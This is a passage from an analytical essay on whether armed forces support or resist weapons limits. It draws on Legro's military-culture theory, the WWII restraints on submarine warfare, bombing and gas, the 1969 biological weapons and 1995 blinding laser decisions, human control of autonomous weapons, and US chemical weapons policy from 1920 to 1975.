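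Officers' caution may depend on whether civilians are in charge. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control. One possible explanation it offers is that officers have strong incentives to promote force but restrain themselves when civilians can punish them for a botched operation. *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) still describes the cross-national findings as mixed.

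Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, analysed 5,400 texts from US deliberations in Cold War crises and found that diplomats were as likely as defence officials to recommend aggressive policies. His main comparison is between civilians, so it is weak evidence about officers. He also found that State Department advisers talked more about an adversary's politics and expressed more uncertainty, since politics is harder to observe than troops and equipment. Similarly, in an argument over a treaty, the defence side could describe fairly confidently what a weapon does, while a diplomat could only estimate how other governments would behave if it were banned. The more confident advice may win even if the diplomat's subject matters more.

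Tier (2021) compared 44 US decisions on the use of force, from the Berlin airlift to the campaign against Islamic State, and found that operations were no more likely to turn out well when military preferences had prevailed than when civilians had insisted on theirs. This weakens any general argument officers might make that they should have a free hand because they know best how to win, although it does not show that they were wrong in any one case.

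### Biological weapons, 1969

The US decision to give up biological weapons may be weaker evidence of military restraint than it first appears, because the Pentagon's request for a review came from a civilian, the defence secretary Melvin Laird. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that he was increasingly worried about the country's chemical and biological programmes and its public position on them. Kissinger's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969) ordered a review the following month. According to the National Security Archive, Laird had the expected criticism of these programmes in mind. Diplomats were also under pressure, and the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* includes a warning from the US representative at the United Nations that his delegation would face considerable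 difficulties if the American position remained unsettled.

That October, the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, summarized the results. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict the effects or confine them to the target. Lethal agents were weapons against whole populations. They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and they would be a slow reply to a biological attack, because the victim would have to detect the attack and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Agents that only incapacitated people might help against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, but only if the United States used them first.

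The staff set out four options for the United States: keep a full capability, keep only incapacitating agents, continue research for both offence and defence, or do only defensive research. Laird's office recommended defensive research only. The typed summary recorded that all other agencies agreed, but someone added "except JCS" (the Joint Chiefs of Staff) by hand. The staff wrote that no agency supported either middle option "except possibly JCS", and that every agency "except possibly JCS" opposed keeping a full capability. So the chiefs wanted to keep more than defensive research, but how much more is unclear from the summary.

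President Nixon sided with Laird. On 25 November he renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, and he extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile and kept only defensive research. The decision left it free to support a treaty that Britain had proposed, which became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

The council staff argued that the weapon could not be aimed or controlled and would arrive too late. A prudent commander might have made the same arguments, but the Pentagon's civilian side acted on them while the chiefs held out against them. The case is therefore good evidence that a defence ministry can promote restraint, but it does little to support the view that officers naturally do so. The chiefs did not oppose every limit in this period, as they had conditionally endorsed the 1963 treaty against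 most nuclear tests.

The weapons' uselessness explains more of the decision than principle does. In the same review, Laird's office wanted to keep chemical weapons because it thought they could deter a chemical attack, so it had no objection in principle to unconventional weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that Nixon ended the offensive programme just as it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". That complicates the explanation but does not overturn it, because a president may have no use for a weapon that performs well in trials. Principle had an indirect effect. The staff counted major political disadvantages against every option that continued offensive work, and those disadvantages existed largely because other governments and the public found such weapons repugnant.

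### Blinding lasers, 1995

A laser that burns the retina can permanently blind a soldier from a long way off. US Army lawyers reviewed anti-personnel lasers in 1988 and found them lawful, reasoning that the injuries were no worse than those from other lawful weapons. In a weapons review, lawyers ask whether existing law forbids the weapon, so even a careful review can approve one that most governments will soon want to ban.

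The Pentagon resisted a ban on blinding lasers until 1995. Sweden, the ICRC and members of Congress had been pressing for one, and Human Rights Watch had publicized American laser programmes. On 1 September the civilian defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the Pentagon would prohibit the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations to ban them. He added that other lasers were vital to modern forces for tasks such as measuring range and guiding weapons. That autumn the Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser, and in October the members of the CCW adopted the protocol.

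The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover blindness as a side effect of lawful uses of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. Armed forces could therefore keep range-finders, target designators and lasers that damage enemy sensors. Scharre and Lamberth say the ban has worked "remarkably well to date" and cite it as an example of a simple rule that every state can understand.

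Principle counted for more here than it had in 1969. Armies were developing these weapons, so somebody expected them to be useful, and campaigners argued mainly that it was cruel to blind people for life. The United States also had a self-interested reason for restraint, because other countries could have built similar lasers and used them against American soldiers. But the Pentagon changed its position only on a narrow class of weapon, and Perry's statement defended all the lasers its forces relied on. He was a civilian responding to public pressure, so the reversal is better evidence about the defence ministry than about the uniformed services. The Pentagon also gave up little military capability, since a soldier with a rifle can already stop an enemy at similar distances.

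## The view that a service's beliefs and habits decide

John Vessey, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, defended landmines but backed the ban on chemical weapons. Neither a general wish to keep weapons nor a general preference for restraint explains both positions. Some scholars therefore argue that armed forces have no fixed attitude to limits, and that a service's response depends on what its members believe about winning wars and what they do every day with their equipment.

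### Legro's theory of military culture

A service's organizational culture is its settled beliefs about how to fight. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, argues that these beliefs shape what armed forces want and thereby what states do. He expects armed forces to behave differently from one another, whereas Posen and other writers he calls traditional expect them to behave alike, and to resist restrictions, because they have similar structures and do similar work. Two air forces may have the same ranks and aircraft, but if one has built its identity on bombing the enemy's homeland and the other on helping tanks advance, they will probably react differently to a ban on bombing cities.

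Legro predicts that a country is likely to do things that lead to escalation if the restricted kind of warfare fits the way its main services prefer to fight. If that kind of warfare clashes with their preferences, he expects the country to support the limit even when the enemy provokes it.

Much of this happens through the information that officers pass on. Suppose a bomber loses its way at night and hits a town that both sides had agreed to spare. The leaders of the bombed country ask their officers whether the enemy meant it. A service that wants to bomb towns will stress the enemy's guilt, urge the government to use the attack as propaganda, and point out the advantages of retaliating in kind. A service that has no use for such bombing will call the attack an accident whatever the evidence, hold back reports that might inflame opinion, and look for ways to signal good will to the enemy.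 Kohn's warning about officers who frame the options applies to both services, although these officers may sincerely believe everything they tell their leaders.

Legro compares this account with two others that leave beliefs out. One is Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, the many small mishaps that make results differ from plans. When the United States tried to rescue its hostages in Iran in 1980, forecasters predicted clear skies, but the helicopters flew into giant dust clouds, and a busload of travellers turned up at the supposedly deserted meeting place. If friction causes limits to fail, they should fail where operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.

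The other account is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to defend itself make others feel less safe. In wartime, each side fears that the other will break a limit first. The fear is worst when a surprise attack would give the attacker an advantage, or when a side that waits might lose its weapons before it can use them. In both accounts, friction and the security dilemma, the danger comes from the situation, so two services in the same situation should behave in much the same way.

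### Three limits in one war

Between the world wars, international opinion condemned three kinds of warfare as inhumane and illegitimate: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and poison gas. When the Second World War began, governments recognized a limit on each and wanted it to hold, although they thought all three militarily significant. The limit on submarine attacks broke down soon after the war began. The limit on bombing lasted longer but then collapsed. Britain and Germany never used gas against each other, though both had prepared to.

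The comparison is useful because the countries, the war and most of the leaders were the same across all three limits. An explanation that predicts the same outcome for all three must therefore be wrong about at least one.

If governments act on strategic calculation, they keep a limit as long as they expect to lose more from retaliation than they would gain by breaking it. Both governments wanted the limits in 1939, so a simple version of this account predicts that all three would hold. An account based on international norms predicts the same, because all three kinds of warfare carried a stigma. Traditional organization theory predicts that all three limits would break, since professional soldiers at war want every means available.

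In Legro's account, the Royal Navy still thought of war at sea as a contest between battleships and gave submarines a minor role, while German naval officers valued them for attacking trade. The Royal Air Force had justified its existence as a separate service by arguing that bombers could win a war, whereas the German air force paid more attention to supporting the army. Neither country's army much liked gas. The cultural view therefore predicts German pressure against the submarine limit, British pressure against the bombing limit, and little pressure from either country against the gas limit.

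| Limit | Strategic calculation | International norms | Traditional organization theory | Military culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Holds | Holds | Breaks | Breaks | Broke early in the war |
| Bombing of non-military targets | Holds | Holds | Breaks | Breaks | Held at first, then broke |
| Poison gas | Holds | Holds | Breaks | Holds | Held |
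| Correct predictions | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | |

This score is crude, and it favors the cultural explanation by comparing it with only the simplest versions of its rivals. A strategist could reply that interests change during a war. By the summer of 1940, Britain depended on imports that submarines could sink and had few ways of hitting Germany except by air, so Germany had a good reason to break the limits on submarine warfare, and Britain had a good reason to break those on bombing. This argument works better for bombing than for submarines. Germany entered the war with fewer than 60 submarines, many of them too small for the Atlantic, and sinking neutral ships risked bringing in the United States, as it had in 1917, so a cautious strategist might have waited.

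Someone who believes in the power of norms could likewise point out that the three norms were not equally strong. Lawyers drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them, so it is not very surprising that restraint in bombing failed. With that correction, the strength of the norms explains two of the three outcomes. The remaining case, submarine warfare, then looks worse for this explanation, because Germany had accepted detailed rules for submarines in 1936 and those rules were the first to be broken.

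How each side handled particular incidents is better evidence for the theory. On 3 September 1939, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning, against Hitler's orders, and killed more than a hundred people. Germany denied responsibility. Its naval command kept pressing Hitler to loosen the restrictions, and he gradually removed them over the next few months. British submarines mostly kept to the rules until the campaign in Norway the following spring.

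In the air, the pressure to escalate came more from Britain. German aircraft bombed central London on the night of 24 August 1940, apparently by mistake, and Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night. British aircraft had already been attacking industry in the Ruhr since May. In December 1943, a German raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship loaded with mustard gas, which injured hundreds of people. Allied commanders tried to keep the cause of the injuries secret, and neither side took the disaster as a reason to start using gas.

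The theory fits the air war least well. The German air force favored supporting the army, but it had still bombed cities in the army's path, including Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. Legro's comparison is limited to restraint between Britain and Germany, which the theory explains reasonably well.

### Can anyone measure a culture?

One objection is that an analyst may infer the German navy's beliefs from how it fought, then use those beliefs to explain how it fought. The organizational argument about obstruction has the same circularity. Legro answers the objection by using prewar evidence from planning papers, regulations, exercises and officers' correspondence. If a navy practised attacking convoys in peacetime, for example, that is evidence of its beliefs from before its restraint was tested. This largely meets the objection, but large services contain factions. An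 analyst still has to decide which officers' papers represent the culture, and may be drawn to the faction that later won.

The theory also rests on three kinds of warfare in one war, which are too few to support much of a generalization. The governments involved were fighting for survival, unlike those in most arms talks. Legro uses this difference to defend his theory. In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, he calls wartime decisions on the use of force "least likely cases" for it, because most scholars expect material dangers to outweigh everything else. If a service's beliefs still affect such decisions, they should affect calmer ones too. This is a fair argument for taking culture seriously, but it does not establish how much weight to give culture in a negotiation about a weapon that no one has yet used on a large scale.

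The hardest objection to answer is that international norms may have helped create military cultures. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation alone does not explain why states refrained from using chemical and nuclear weapons, and that any adequate explanation must give norms a significant role. Perhaps armies disliked gas partly because respectable opinion had condemned it since the First World War. If so, crediting the army's culture for the restraint overlooks the norm's influence on that culture.

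In *Which norms matter?* (1997), Legro accepts that norms against especially cruel weapons may have real effects, and asks which norms do. A service's shared beliefs are norms too, and he thinks they can outweigh those that governments proclaim. The three-way comparison supports him, because the condemnation of submarine attacks did not change German naval officers' beliefs. Proclaimed norms therefore cannot have shaped every service's culture equally, though one may well have shaped the armies' view of gas. Legro also observes that stigmas against weapons can have little logic behind them. The Allies accepted the use of flamethrowers against Japanese soldiers in caves, while some people thought it illegitimate to use gas for the same purpose.

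The theory also has a practical consequence. Governments have tried to prevent unwanted escalation with agreements, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and with devices, such as the locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Legro thinks leaders must also pay attention to what their services believe, and he says this may require a new kind of civil–military relations. That would demand a lot of civilians, because under Huntington's objective control politicians don't interfere with officers' ideas about how to fight.

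### Norms that nobody negotiates

Legro studies whether a limit survives after governments have agreed on it. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss focus more on how armed forces settle what conduct is acceptable without any agreement. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), they describe practices as "patterned ways of doing things" and argue that these can establish standards of appropriateness even if the people involved never intend to make a rule or discuss one.

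Bode and Huelss's main precedent is the armed drone. No treaty prohibits drones as a class of weapon, so whether a strike is lawful depends on how a state carries it out. Once some states could use drones for small operations over many years, they came to treat targeted killing as acceptable, which Bode and Huelss consider a significant departure from earlier understandings. These states also reinterpreted the law to justify their actions. According to Bode and Huelss, states now agree less about the content of core rules on the use of force than they did ten years earlier.

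They worry that something similar is happening with autonomous weapons while diplomats argue over definitions. Some government experts have disputed whether fully autonomous weapons exist or ever will, which lets them avoid discussing the automated functions that militaries have already added, one at a time, to ordinary weapons. By the time governments agree on what to prohibit, much of it may already be standard military equipment.

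Official texts leave plenty of room for a service's beliefs and habits to shape norms. Bode points out that the principles CCW experts adopted in 2019, the declaration from the 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague and the US political declaration all support some form of human involvement or oversight. She regards this as a soft legal norm whose content remains unclear. Nobody has said how much control is enough, so she looks for the answer in what militaries build and use.

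### From gunner to supervisor

Before automation, an operator defending a warship against aircraft and missiles watched the radar, worked out whether a mark on the screen was an airliner or an attacker, decided which threat was most urgent, aimed and fired. The work was slow, but the operator studied the target throughout and had their own reasons for shooting or holding fire.

Low-flying missiles made slow reactions dangerous, so designers first automated sensing and aiming. The French Crotale system detects and tracks targets automatically to react faster. The operator can overrule its choice of sensor, but only for a limited time. At this stage a person may still decide what the target is.

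Automated target recognition then takes over part of that decision. The operator sees an object that the system has already classified through a process that is hard to follow. To disagree, the operator needs independent evidence about the target, but the system now does the work that used to give a person that evidence.

The remaining human role is supervision. A person "in the loop" must authorize each attack, while a person "on the loop" watches a system that will attack unless someone stops it. Suppose a missile approaches at 300 metres per second and the system first classifies it 3 kilometres away, ten seconds before it arrives. If the gun needs six seconds to aim, fire and destroy the missile at a safe distance, the operator has at most four seconds to intervene. These figures are invented, but the crews Bode studied often have no more time than that. Four seconds is too short to investigate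 a target, so the operator can only decide whether to trust the system.

Each change had a sensible military reason, and nobody had to propose that four seconds of supervision amounts to adequate human control. But navies bought the systems, wrote manuals for them and trained crews to use them. On Bode's account, such habits become standards because an engineer who later designs a weapon for another purpose can cite them as proof that a brief chance to veto an attack is normal.

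The weapons in this example protect a ship from something about to hit it, and they operate mostly over open water. A navy could, without contradiction, accept four seconds there and demand much more time before an attack in a town. Bode needs evidence that the low standard spreads to other weapons.

AutoNorms, the research project her note draws on, looked for such evidence in two other kinds of system. Loitering munitions, such as the Harpy and Kargu-2, are in service with at least 15 militaries. Most manufacturers say that a person is in or on the loop, but many also hint that their weapons could attack without one. AI decision support systems help staffs analyse information and select targets before anyone launches a weapon. Across all three kinds of system, Bode found that people still take part, and often authorize the particular attack, but that the quality of their control suffers,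 partly because they may have to oversee several connected systems at once.

This is reasonable evidence of a common pattern, but it doesn't show that one system caused the next. Armies may have reduced the human role each time because they wanted speed, without copying anyone. The data also come from open sources, which are better at describing what a weapon can do than how its crews use it. As the Kargu-2 showed, a manufacturer's brochure can overstate or understate what a weapon does.

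### Habit, law and consent

A practice becomes customary international law only if it is general among states and they accept it as law. Bode and Huelss concede that the practices they study fall well short of this standard. They distinguish a legal order, made of rules, from a normative order, made of regular practices and the understandings that go with them.

The concession avoids one criticism but invites another, because it is unclear in what sense states hold a standard that they have neither written down nor accepted as an obligation. Many states with automated air defences may have bought the equipment without considering the operator's role, and a purchase alone does not show that a state accepts a principle. Some of these states also support a treaty that would require more human control in other weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink's test, whether people feel a need to explain a departure,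 would help. If an officer insisted on thirty seconds for the operator and had to justify this to colleagues as an odd request, that would be evidence that a standard exists. Procurement records and training manuals might contain such cases, but sales material will not.

The history of the submarine rules suggests that practice can damage a norm without replacing it. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the rules. It declined to base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the US Navy had done the same in the Pacific from the first day. The judges still treated the rules as law, but years of common practice by the main naval powers had made them very hard to enforce. If the same happens with autonomous weapons, governments could adopt a strong rule on human control and find that no one is in a position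 to punish a breach.

Habits can also come from people other than officers. Engineers decide what appears on the operator's screen, companies decide which functions to offer, and civilian officials approve the purchase. Legro's theory is about what a service believes, so it cannot account for a standard that comes with the equipment. Bode and Huelss's argument can, but it is then less specifically about the uniformed services.

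### What evidence could settle

The two views differ most directly on whether services with similar weapons respond differently to the same limit. On the organizational view, they should resist in much the same way. Legro expects their responses to vary with beliefs that an analyst can document beforehand. Comparing two navies under one treaty would be a fair test if they faced similar threats.

Legro's theory implies that a service might willingly give up an effective weapon that does not suit its way of fighting, and might cling to a favourite weapon that performs badly. If usefulness matters most, trials and war plans should predict a service's position better than its traditions do. If professional restraint matters most, officers should care mainly about whether troops can aim the weapon and contain its effects. Weapons that rate well on one of these measures and badly on another can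 help distinguish the three explanations.

The best evidence that officers naturally support restraint would be records of them proposing or supporting limits before ministers and campaigners applied pressure. On biological weapons and blinding lasers, the Pentagon's civilian leaders announced the policy change or argued for it, so supporters of this view need better examples.

When officers do endorse a limit, what they ask for in return can indicate their motives. Demands for inspections and proof of the enemy's compliance would suggest concern for the safety of their forces, while demands for new programmes that recover whatever the treaty takes away would suggest that the service is protecting itself. Officers may ask for both, in which case the demands they are prepared to drop would help show which concern is stronger.

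Another test is whether armed forces change their equipment to fit a rule or negotiators write the rule to fit the equipment. Bode and Huelss would expect mostly the second, with exemptions for systems already in service. The blinding laser protocol offers some evidence of both, since the US Army cancelled a weapon but kept its laser range-finders.

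## Does military usefulness decide? The record on chemical weapons

Sceptics of arms control often say that governments ban only weapons their soldiers can do without, and poison gas is their usual example. All the main armies used it in the First World War. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a short history of the treaty that followed, gas caused more than a million casualties and over 100,000 deaths. But it won no campaign, and masks soon made it less effective. If the sceptics are right, limits on gas should have held when armies had no use for it and failed when they wanted it. Legro attributed the restraint in using gas during the Second World War to armies' dislike of it, but officers' opinions varied a good deal before, during and after that war.

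### What officers told the diplomats

In 1920 Britain raised the question of gas with the new League of Nations, which passed it to an advisory commission made up entirely of officers. Zanders describes their answer in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a centenary study with the same title as the short history. The officers thought gas was cruel, but no crueller than some other methods as long as armies used it only against combatants. They said that limits on peacetime production would not prevent its use in war and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Zanders concludes that the officers had very little interest in restricting weapons. He finds much the same reluctance among the League's politicians and diplomats, some of whom hoped to abolish war and saw no point in regulating how states fought it.

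Experts at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 did not favor a ban either. Price and Tannenwald report that a subcommittee unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, with limits only on its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed an absolute ban on first use anyway, and the conference accepted it. The US Senate approved the resulting treaty without a dissenting vote, but the treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

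So civilians overruled expert advice, which the sceptics' account does not predict. But the delegates did not think they were giving up much. According to Price and Tannenwald, they believed they were repeating old promises, such as the 1899 Hague declaration against gas shells, which had not prevented gas warfare, and they knew the treaty would still let every army prepare for gas warfare. Because nobody expected the ban to have much effect, officers had little reason to oppose it.

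### Amos Fries and the Senate

At a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in 1925, the United States proposed to ban exports of gas for use in war. France suggested a protocol against using it at all, and Poland proposed adding bacteriological weapons. Governments signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous...*

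The protocol is in effect only a promise among its parties not to use gas first against one another. Zanders explains that it works like a contract. A party may use gas against a state that never joined, and may reply with gas if an enemy breaks the promise. Britain, France and the Soviet Union stated this explicitly when they joined. The protocol also doesn't restrict making or storing chemical weapons, so an army could accept it and keep all its chemical shells.

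The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service fought chemical disarmament. The Army created the service in 1918. After the armistice, the Army's chief of staff, Peyton March, wanted to close it, but Congress made it permanent in 1920. General Amos Fries, who led it from that year until 1929, thought disarmament was a communist plot. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* describes how the service kept promoting gas despite small budgets, public pressure for disarmament and the wishes of successive presidents.

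He had allies in Congress, the chemical industry, the American Chemical Society and several veterans' groups. According to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online exhibit on the episode, their main arguments were that gas was humane and would shorten wars, that a ban would leave the country unprepared, and that no treaty could control a weapon everybody knew how to make. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Senator David Reed told his colleagues that without gas, American troops would have to blow up or bayonet the "next savage race" they fought, instead of blinding its soldiers for an hour and disarming them.

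The claim that gas was humane had some support, since roughly one gas casualty in ten died, according to wartime figures. But according to Price and Tannenwald, the chemical industry and the gas services in the United States and Britain had spent the previous few years wildly exaggerating the danger of new gases, in order to win tariffs for chemical firms and keep the gas departments open. The campaign frightened the public so much that it led to new efforts at a ban. Fries and his allies then had to reassure people about a weapon they had advertised as terrifying.

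The protocol's opponents still won in the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee reported favourably on it in 1926 and the White House supported ratification, but the full Senate never voted on it. The Army as a whole was not responsible. It had given the gas service very little money, and General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, publicly supported the protocol. A ban can therefore fail even when most soldiers have little enthusiasm for the weapon. A small branch that exists only because of that weapon will care about the ban far more than the rest of the army does, and it needs to block the ban at only one stage of approval.

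The Senate had unanimously approved the Washington treaty, which contained much the same ban on gas, four years before the protocol stalled. The usefulness of gas hardly changed in that time, but the protocol's opponents were better organized than the treaty's had been. The administration had also been more careful in 1922, when it put a senator on the delegation, which *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* suggests may explain the treaty's warmer reception.

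The lobby kept the United States out of the treaty for half a century, but it did not get the Army to use gas. In June 1943 President Roosevelt said that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons and promised that the United States would use them only if its enemies did so first. His phrase closely follows the preamble of the treaty, which the United States had not ratified. According to *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), his administration nonetheless oversaw the largest increase in chemical weapons production in American history.

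### Enlisted men in Hawaii, 1944

*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) offers rare evidence of what ordinary soldiers thought about a forbidden weapon during a war. It uses a declassified 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted US soldiers in Hawaii. Wartime was a hard test for any taboo, because the men were in a total war against an enemy that had itself used chemical weapons. Up to 91 per cent supported using them against Japan, with 24 per cent in favour of using them first and 67 per cent in favour of using them in retaliation.

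The 91 per cent is weaker evidence against the norm than it looks. Retaliation was Roosevelt's declared policy and the protocol allowed it, so two-thirds of the men held the same position as their president. Only the 24 per cent wanted to break the rule as governments then understood it. But a taboo in the strict sense makes using the weapon unthinkable whatever the enemy does, and very few of these soldiers felt that way.

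The men surveyed were probably air service troops, who supported aircraft from bases. Infantry who had to clear caves might have been readier to use gas first. The National Archives lists an October 1944 survey on chemical warfare training in an air service command in the Central Pacific, with the number 648 beside it. A few months later, the War Department's *What the Soldier Thinks* (1945), a digest of troop surveys, reported on gas training among "air service troops in a Pacific zone". If both refer to the survey that produced the 24 per cent, as seems likely, and if 648 is the number of respondents, the sampling error on that figure is about three percentage points either way.

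The digest also helps to explain why so many chose retaliation. About two-thirds of the men it covered thought Japan was distinctly likely to use gas against American troops, and more than 80 per cent felt they knew enough to protect themselves.

The article compares soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in training with soldiers who had not, and finds that exposure reduced support for using chemical weapons. It concludes that a visceral experience can strengthen a taboo even where the surroundings encourage people to break it. If the units that sent their men through the gas chamber differed in other ways, such as being better led, those differences might account for some of the effect. Resentment of the drill is a less likely explanation, since about eight in ten of the men in the digest approved of it.

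The drill's purpose was to teach men to trust their masks, not to change their opinions about the ethics of gas. Several asked for more realism, including one who suggested vomiting gas. So instruction can change soldiers' views of a weapon without anyone intending it. But the American Legion's members had faced real gas in France, and their organization still defended it. The Legion's legislative committee may not have spoken for the men who were gassed, or the memory may have faded. Tear gas in training might also affect a soldier's views differently from a gas attack in the trenches, particularly if he had seen what shellfire did to the man beside him.

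### General Marshall's proposal

By the spring of 1945, American troops had spent months attacking Japanese soldiers who held out in caves and bunkers. Many men died in the close fighting to clear these positions. Gas is heavier than air and sinks into such places. *Blood Gas Morality*, a wartime article in Time, reported a consensus among military thinkers that gas would save Allied lives in the caves of Japan's home islands. It added that the decision belonged to politics and public morals.

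George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, agreed with the military thinkers. On 29 May 1945 he met Henry Stimson, the civilian secretary of war, and Stimson's assistant John McCloy to discuss how to end the war with fewer casualties. Bernstein (2015), in *Gen. Marshall and the Atomic Bombing of Japanese Cities*, writes that Marshall hoped to use gas, which would have broken Roosevelt's pledge, and that the two civilians showed no interest in endorsing this. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles*, Marshall did not want to gas cities or large bodies of troops. Under his plan, soldiers would first call on the defenders of a cave or bunker to surrender, and would use gas only if they refused.

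Marshall still cared about moral limits. At the same meeting he argued against dropping the atomic bomb on a city without warning, and suggested a purely military target such as a naval base. He seems to have distinguished between killing civilians, which troubled him, and choosing how to kill soldiers who would otherwise kill his own men.

Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses Marshall's proposal to argue that a taboo can stop constraining a person when it conflicts with another norm he takes seriously. Psychologists have studied values that people normally refuse to trade away. Someone who would never violate such a value for convenience may do so if keeping it means sacrificing another. An officer's duty to protect his troops is one such value. If Dolan is right, whether soldiers find a weapon repugnant will not predict what they recommend late in a war with heavy casualties.

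Accounts differ on who stopped the plan. According to the museum, Marshall asked President Truman for approval and Truman refused, citing Roosevelt's policy. Other accounts give more credit to Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, who pointed out that Roosevelt's pledge still stood. In Bernstein's version, the idea ran into trouble earlier, with Stimson and McCloy. These accounts could all be true, since a proposal can meet resistance at several levels. In each of them, Roosevelt's pledge made it harder for Marshall, the country's most respected soldier, to get a weapon he thought would save American lives.

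The promise had to hold for only eleven more weeks before Japan surrendered. Richard Frank, the historian who wrote the museum's account, thinks that heavy casualties in an invasion might have revived the idea of using gas, perhaps on a larger scale. American planners were also considering using a chemical to destroy Japan's rice crop, which might have starved millions. Frank records the practical objections that the chemical might not be ready before 1946 and that whoever occupied Japan would need the food. Nobody in his account objected on moral grounds, which suggests that the norm against gas did not extend to every other use of chemicals in war.

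### Why nobody used it

Price and Tannenwald argue that deterrence, the usual explanation for the absence of gas from the battlefields of Europe, is only part of the reason. Each side did fear retaliation in kind, but states also refrained in wars where the enemy could not have replied with gas, including Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. Germany and Britain both bombed cities knowing that it would bring retaliation, so Price and Tannenwald ask why gas in particular should have deterred anyone. People dreaded it more than firebombs, even though soldiers can protect themselves against gas better than against most new weapons. They answer that treaties and public argument had already set gas apart from other weapons, so using it would have looked like crossing a line.

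Historians often say that neither side was prepared for chemical warfare when the Second World War began. Price and Tannenwald attribute this unpreparedness itself largely to legal and moral opposition between the wars, which kept gas from becoming a normal part of an army's equipment. The American record fits this fairly well, since the gas service was short of money in those years. But that was partly because other officers doubted gas, and their doubts may have had more to do with its dependence on the wind than with the law.

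Their weakest example is Japan. They say the United States refrained from using gas against it despite facing no threat of retaliation, but Japan had used gas in China, and the soldiers in the Army's digest expected it to be used on them. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* also argues that the alliance controlled American policy on gas. American use of gas in the Pacific might have given Germany an excuse to use it on British cities. Marshall raised his proposal three weeks after Germany surrendered, when that danger had passed. The timing is what we would expect if deterrence had held him back before, though it doesn't prove that it had.

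But deterrence cannot explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in 1945. By the end of May, gas looked useful, Germany could no longer retaliate, and Japan was in a poor position to do so. The head of the Army wanted to use it, but the president refused. This is the best evidence in the record that a norm prevented the use of gas when neither fear of retaliation nor a lack of military usefulness would have done so alone. It is only one decision, however, and it depended on a president who chose to honour his predecessor's word.

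States have used gas mostly against enemies who lacked protection and could not retaliate with gas. Italy did so in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although it had ratified the protocol, and Japan did so in China. Price and Tannenwald think ideas about civilization mattered, because European powers regarded the ban as a rule among themselves, and Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. Military usefulness could also explain these cases, since gas works best on people without masks. The American decision not to use gas against Japan in 1945 helps a little to separate the two explanations. Truman called the Japanese "savages" in his diary that July, so contempt for an enemy was not enough to suspend the rule, at least once a president had stated it publicly and without exceptions.

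### Tear gas and the fifty-year delay

President Truman withdrew the protocol from the Senate after the war, along with other old treaties. When the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council in 1952 to call on all states to ratify it, the United States and nine other members abstained, and the resolution failed. American policy then became more permissive. According to Mauroni, President Eisenhower allowed the armed forces to consider using chemical and biological weapons in a general war, subject to the president's approval.

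In 1966 Hungary accused the United States of violating the Geneva Protocol by using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. American officials replied that the protocol did not cover either. In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3, that international law forbade the use of all chemical agents in war. Only Australia and Portugal voted with the United States. In November 1969, on the day he gave up biological weapons, President Nixon announced that he would send the protocol back to the Senate. He reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal gas first and extended that promise to incapacitating chemicals, but not to tear gas or herbicides.

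This time the Senate committee wanted a stricter treaty than the administration did. Its chairman, William Fulbright, told Nixon in 1971 that many members would rather wait than ratify with those exceptions, and the committee put the protocol aside. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a civilian body, eventually mediated between the committee and the Defense Department. President Ford kept the official interpretation of the treaty but promised, as a matter of national policy, not to use the disputed chemicals first except in a few situations. Troops could use herbicides to clear plants around their bases. They could use tear gas to control rioting prisoners, rescue downed aircrew and protect convoys behind the lines, and against enemies who hid behind civilians. The president had to approve any use in war in advance.

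Senators asked Fred Ikle, the agency's director, what would stop a later president from widening these exceptions. He said that nothing in law would, but that the political repercussions made it "extremely unlikely to happen". The Senate approved the protocol unanimously on 16 December 1974, and Ford ratified it on 22 January 1975.

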